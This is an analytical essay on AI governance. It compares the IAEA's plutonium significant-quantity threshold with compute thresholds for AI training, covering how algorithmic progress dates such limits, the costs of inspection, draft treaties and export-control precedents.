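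Regulators can reduce the conflict by using more than one test. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, or with user counts to catch the most widely used. They advise against replacing compute with "effective compute", which adjusts the total for algorithmic progress, because there is no standard way to measure it and a regulator could not easily check a company's figure. The EU already has a second test in its power to designate individual models. The Commission can consider a model's number of users and access to tools, so it could regulate a highly capable model trained with only 10^24 FLOP. But someone would first have to notice the model's capabilities, and its developer would not have had to notify the Commission under the compute threshold.

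## How far does the nuclear case carry over to AI?

The history of the SQ is a better guide to how institutions treat an outdated number than to where an AI threshold should be. It suggests that an easy legal procedure is not enough to get a limit tightened if the change would burden those who must approve it. But compute thresholds go out of date far faster than the SQ has, and a wrong one can do more damage, because a developer just below it may have no duties at all.

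### Earlier comparisons

Many writers have compared AI governance with nuclear safeguards, but apparently none has asked what the SQ's history implies for compute thresholds. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, comes closest. In a note on inspections, he mentions critics who think the SQs are two to eight times too high. In a separate note on a possible AI treaty, he says that a compute threshold should ideally change as algorithms become more efficient, so that it keeps covering high-risk development. The comparison below is therefore largely new, with no specialist literature to test it against.

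Other work compares different parts of the two systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA and likens monitoring a training run to monitoring uranium enrichment. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools the IAEA uses. One is the itemised list of nuclear material at a plant, whose AI equivalent could be a list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre. She thinks such a list is unlikely in the short term because no international body could require it. Her main text does not discuss how much hardware would count as significant.

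### What the numbers stand for

Regulators use both numbers because they can measure kilograms and operations more easily than danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the analogy explicitly, arguing that compute largely determines what an AI system can do, just as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. It cites a correlation of over 95% between compute and benchmark performance, and scaling laws that have held across fifteen orders of magnitude. This evidence supports any particular threshold less than it seems to, because a tenfold error hardly shows on so wide a scale, and the EU's threshold and California's differ by a factor of ten.

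AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that the strategic value of AI is continuous, not binary. This contrast with nuclear weapons is a little too sharp, since the yield of a bomb also varies and the IAEA's definition covers weak bombs as well as strong ones. But below some amount of plutonium no nuclear explosion is possible, even if outsiders don't know exactly what that minimum is. Nobody has found a similar minimum for the compute needed for a dangerous AI model.

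The SQ also concerns a kind of weapon that people have built, so critics of the 8 kg value for plutonium could point to the 6.1 kg of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, admits that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train an automated AI researcher or a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people).

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that proposals for AI treaties suggested thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest, whereas the proposed plutonium values differ by a factor of eight. Some of the spread comes from different aims, because a threshold for requiring a licence can be lower than one for banning training. Even so, an AI regulator would start with much less idea of the right number than the IAEA had in 1977.

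### A closer equivalent: the number of chips

Baker's estimate of inspection costs contains something more like an SQ than any limit in FLOP. Suppose a treaty restricts large training runs, and inspectors check a random sample of the world's AI chips for tampering or removal. Baker plans the sample around *M*, the number of chips a state would need for a serious violation. With *N* chips in total and a target probability *p* of finding at least one of the misused chips, inspectors who check each selected chip once a year must examine

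*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*).

The IAEA's sampling formula is nearly the same, with the number of items that make up one SQ in place of *M*. Baker's version is slightly conservative because it allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If a violation takes 10,000 of them, the lower of the two figures Baker considers, inspectors need to sample about 4,650 chips for a 90% chance of detection. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the number of chips needed falls at the same rate, a violation would take about 370 chips after three years, and inspectors would need to sample about 126,000 for the same chance of detection.

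This part of the analogy works well. As with small items of plutonium, halving *M*, the amount that matters, roughly doubles the number of checks needed. An inspectorate with a fixed budget would be tempted to keep the old value of *M*. If it did, it would go on reporting a 90% chance of detection when the real chance was lower.

### What a wrong value permits

A compute threshold usually has a different legal effect from an SQ. A state that diverts 4 kg of plutonium, half an SQ, breaks its safeguards agreement, and inspectors have some chance of noticing. A developer who trains a dangerous model just below a compute threshold may break no rule and have nothing to report. Setting the threshold too high is therefore a worse problem for AI, because it may leave the dangerous activity legal, whereas an SQ that is too high weakens the IAEA's enforcement of a prohibition that still applies.

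The exemption limit in INFCIRC/153 is a better match for AI compute thresholds than the SQ is, because it also decides whether the rules apply. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt up to 1 kg of plutonium from safeguards, an eighth of an SQ. Even if a bomb takes 4 kg instead of 8, the exempted amount is only a quarter of what a state needs, so the margin protects against an error in the estimate.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with a similar margin. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The 1 kg exemption has kept most of its margin for half a century, but algorithmic progress would use up the treaty's hundredfold margin in 4.2 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and in 1.7 years if it improved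 16-fold.

The precedents Scher and colleagues cite for numerical limits include the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the displacement of warships. The 1974 cap applied to the size of the explosion itself, so better bomb designs could not make it more permissive. The naval treaty is closer to a compute threshold, because naval engineers could still look for ways to build a better ship of the same weight.

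A missed violation also has different consequences in the two cases. A state that diverts one SQ has material for about one bomb and must divert more to build another, so inspectors who discover the loss late can still prevent a second bomb. A trained model is software, as AI Frontiers points out, and people can copy it indefinitely. Discovering an illegal training run a year later might do little good if the developer had already released the model.

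### How fast the numbers go out of date

Critics say the plutonium value, which SAGSI recommended about half a century ago, is two to eight times too high. The table shows how soon an AI threshold would be wrong by the same factors at three of the estimated rates of algorithmic progress.

| Improvement in efficiency per year | Twofold gap after | Eightfold gap after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 1.9 years |
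| 6 times | 4.6 months | 1.2 years |
| 16 times | 3 months | 9 months |

If the plutonium gap had widened steadily from zero in 1977, it would have grown by 1.4% to 4.3% a year. This overstates the drift, because the IAEA's value was probably higher than a skilled designer needed from the start.

So the IAEA could have kept its value fairly accurate with occasional reviews. At 4.3% a year, a value that was right at one review would be about 50% too high ten years later. AI thresholds would need much more frequent reviews. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review a treaty's threshold. Between two such meetings, the gap could grow threefold at the slowest rate in the table and 16-fold at the fastest.

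This difference in speed makes the nuclear case poor evidence that an outdated compute threshold would be harmless. Nobody is known to have built a bomb with material that inspectors missed because the SQ was too high, but the SQ was wrong by a limited factor and other safeguards supplemented it. A compute threshold left unchanged for ten years would be wrong by a factor of 59,000 even at the slowest rate in the table, if progress continued that long.

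### Who can measure the gap, and who pays to close it

Secrecy long kept outsiders from measuring the gap between the IAEA's plutonium threshold and the amount a weapon needs, but the 4 kg figure that the United States eventually disclosed would not go out of date. Knowledge about AI is more open, because anyone can test a released model and many developers publish their methods. But the amount of compute needed for a given capability changes every few months, researchers disagree about how to measure it, and the companies with the newest methods have commercial reasons to keep them secret.

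Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would give regulators better information than the IAEA had. Anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to submit the code and data, and the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training. Its staff could then see how capable models of a given size were becoming and adjust the limits. The IAEA had no comparable way to learn how much plutonium a new bomb-maker would need, since it could hardly observe states designing bombs.

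Even with better information, the governments that decide on a stricter limit under the draft treaty would also have to pay for it, as at the IAEA. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would fund the regular budget, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Most frontier AI development takes place in these two countries, so a lower threshold would restrict their own companies and could increase what the two governments pay.

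Under a national law, developers bear most of the cost of complying. They can lobby over the threshold but don't vote on it, and France and Germany's efforts on behalf of local companies show that lobbying. If a lower threshold covers more developers, the regulator also needs more staff, which legislators have to fund.

### Does it help to keep the number out of the treaty?

The IAEA could probably have lowered the SQ without amending a treaty, but it did not. The drafters of an AI agreement could put its numbers in an annex or a guideline that officials can change, so that the numbers don't become outdated. The nuclear case suggests that this would remove the legal obstacle to a change, but not the burden that making the change places on those officials.

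A single case cannot establish this, especially because the IAEA may have sincerely believed that a newcomer needed 8 kg, and it had more urgent problems after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. The table adds five other limits to help separate the effect of legal rank from the effect of cost.

| Limit | Who had to agree to a change | Proposed or actual change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQ for plutonium | IAEA staff, in practice with the Board's support | Stricter, at members' expense | Unchanged since 1977 |
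| IAEA timeliness goals | The same | Looser for some states | Changed |
| Small quantities protocol | The Board, then each state | Stricter, mostly for states with little nuclear material | Board agreed in 2005; 15 states still had the old text in 2024 |
| US limits on computer exports | The president, with a review period for Congress | Looser | Raised 95-fold from 1996 to 2002 |
| US limits on AI chip exports | The US government | Stricter, at chipmakers' expense | Tightened after just over a year |
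| EU compute threshold | Mainly the European Commission | Looser | Unchanged so far |

The limits on computer exports are the clearest example of a threshold that was easy to loosen. From January 1996, American companies needed a licence to sell a computer to a military buyer in countries such as China and Russia if it could perform more than 2,000 million theoretical operations a second. By early 2002, Presidents Clinton and Bush had raised this limit to 190,000 million, slightly more than doubling it each year on average. Congress tried to slow the increases with a 1997 law that made the president wait 180 days before raising a related limit, above which exporters had to notify the government. In 2000, Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

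The government raised the limit partly to lighten burdens, but also because fast computers were becoming common. A limit of 2,000 million operations per second would soon have covered ordinary office machines, too many for any licensing office to track. A computer of that speed was still just as useful for designing weapons in 2002 as in 1996. The main argument for raising the EU's threshold is also that the models above it are becoming common.

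The limits on AI chips show that a government can also tighten a numerical threshold quickly. Ansari describes the US restrictions on exports to China, introduced in October 2022 and revised in October 2023, which use chip performance to define what companies may not sell. After the first round, Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed just within the limits, and the second round restricted those chips too. This cost one of the largest US companies a good deal of business. The government went ahead because it saw a security threat, and it did not need the consent of Nvidia or China.

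Two large member states asked for a higher EU threshold and the Commission has not yet provided one, so the case does not fit a simple rule that loosening is easy. Six hand-picked cases can't prove much, but they fit an explanation based on who bears the burden better than one based on legal rank. The IAEA loosened its timeliness goals but not the SQ, though both had the same low legal rank. The Board tightened the small quantities protocol even though it needed every state's consent, and the change put little burden on the states with large nuclear industries.

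A threshold's legal status matters once the body that sets it wants to change it. Nineteen years after the IAEA Board revised the small quantities protocol, some states had not accepted the new text. An AI limit that needed every government's consent would be badly out of date by then. Drafters are therefore right to make the number easy to change, though this may not be enough to keep it up to date.

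### Changing what happens if nobody acts

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues lets the head of the technical body change the FLOP limits immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and any member can block approval. One government could therefore undo a reduction by refusing to agree. The IAEA's members were in much the same position, since the 8 kg value stayed in place as long as they did nothing.

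Scheduled reductions would instead require anyone who preferred a higher limit to argue for it. A law could divide its threshold by three every year unless the regulator published a decision to stop. Developers might find this easier to plan for than irregular revisions, because they could look up the limit for the date when a training run would end. Each power to pause or speed up the schedule would make the limit less predictable.

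The rate is harder to defend, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely that any schedule is likely to be wrong. Cutting the threshold to a third each year would be too slow if the true rate of progress were sixfold, but after three years the threshold would be eight times too high, compared with 216 times if it had never been cut. If progress slowed, the same cuts would extend the law to models no more capable than those it originally left out. It seems sensible to start with a rate near the bottom of the range and adjust it using test results.

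As a threshold falls, it also covers more developers, including smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level at which a control stops working. According to a source they cite, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller data centres. Using Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, and 100 could complete it in about four months.

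The ban at 10^24 FLOP is therefore already too low to enforce by satellite alone. The draft treaty also lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, because these would need two years to reach the banned level. If the limit fell threefold a year, it would be ten times lower after 2.1 years, and the same 16 chips could reach it in 73 days. The treaty's authorities would then have to reduce the number of unmonitored chips too, although Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A schedule for lowering the limit therefore needs a minimum, below which regulators rely on something other than a training limit.

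Lawmakers could instead let a threshold expire unless they renew it, but this works only if they choose in advance what replaces it. If nothing does, opponents of the rule can end it by blocking renewal. If a lower threshold takes effect by default, those who want the old one must get it renewed. Deadlock could then lead to a strict limit that hardly anyone wanted, and developers would have to plan for both outcomes. Renewal can also become routine, as the IAEA's reissue of the same SQ values in successive glossaries suggests.

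### Making the deciding body give its reasons

The IAEA's unpublished reviews of the SQ considered the cost of safeguards together with the physics. An AI regulator could separate the technical estimate from the question of cost. An expert panel would publish its estimate of how much compute now produces the capability that the law is meant to cover, and the deciding body would have to adopt that number or explain within a fixed time why it had not. If the body kept a higher threshold because a lower one was too expensive, it would have to give that as its reason.

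California's annual departmental review provides part of this arrangement, though the Legislature does not have to act on the recommendations. The nuclear case suggests that the duty to respond matters, because neither the IAEA spokesman's admission in 1994 nor the American 4 kg figure forced the agency's Board to decide.

The objection to an expert panel is that its members would not give a single answer. Estimates of annual progress range from threefold to 60-fold, so officials who wanted to keep the old number could choose the study that best supported it. A panel would also need unpublished information from the companies it was helping to regulate. It could reduce the first problem by giving a range and stating whether the current threshold is above or below it. A panel would cost little and would not require anyone to predict progress years ahead, which makes it more attractive than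 a schedule alone.

### Paying for a stricter limit

If the cost of inspections discouraged the IAEA's members from lowering the SQ, an AI agreement could settle in advance how to fund additional inspections. The inspectorate's budget could rise by formula whenever the threshold fell, or developers could pay a fee for each model above it. The body that sets the threshold could then lower it without having to find new money each time.

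Inspecting AI chips might be expensive. Baker estimates that the direct costs would be lower than or roughly similar to those of IAEA inspections, by which he means less than ten times as large. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. But Baker's formula implies that the number of chips to check triples each time the number needed for a violation falls to a third. If that happened every year, the workload would grow tenfold in just over two years, and few governments would agree to a budget that grew as fast.

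Fees would move the cost of oversight to developers but create other problems. A flat fee would be trivial for the largest companies and a serious burden for the small ones that become regulated as the threshold falls. A fee based on compute would be fairer, but it would raise the least money from the many small developers who added most to the regulator's workload. The regulator would also collect more in fees if the threshold were lower, so a different body should set it.

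### Controls that do not depend on the number

The IAEA partly made up for a high SQ with measures that work whatever its value, such as seals and environmental sampling. Similarly, Koopmanschap and Barten find that if authorities track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they don't have to start again when the compute threshold falls. This is plausible because manufacturing is concentrated enough. ASML makes all the machines for the most advanced lithography, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

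Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced chips to their owners. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. If that number were 500,000, just 1% of them would be 5,000 chips, far more than the hundred that could complete a 10^24 run in four months. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics chips, which could become important if training needed much less compute.

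Devices inside the chips could count operations or enforce limits, but they are not ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 420 to 6,600 before most chips had the devices.

Capability tests measure the danger more directly than compute thresholds do, since a model that can help build a biological weapon is dangerous however little compute its developer used. But a developer can test a model only once it exists, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that this may be too late to contain it. Scholefield and colleagues say the tests are also unreliable. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the results, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that such tests cannot certify a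 system as safe. The tests are more useful for showing that a compute threshold has become too high than for replacing it.

Scher and colleagues propose a more drastic solution: slowing the progress that makes the threshold outdated. Their treaty would restrict research into better training methods and allow monitored runs to use only techniques on an approved list. If this worked, a fixed limit could stay accurate for years. But inspectors can't count or seal a new algorithm, which may exist only as an idea in one researcher's head. The restrictions would also stop much harmless and useful work, so governments would probably accept them only if they were already convinced that AI progress itself was the danger.
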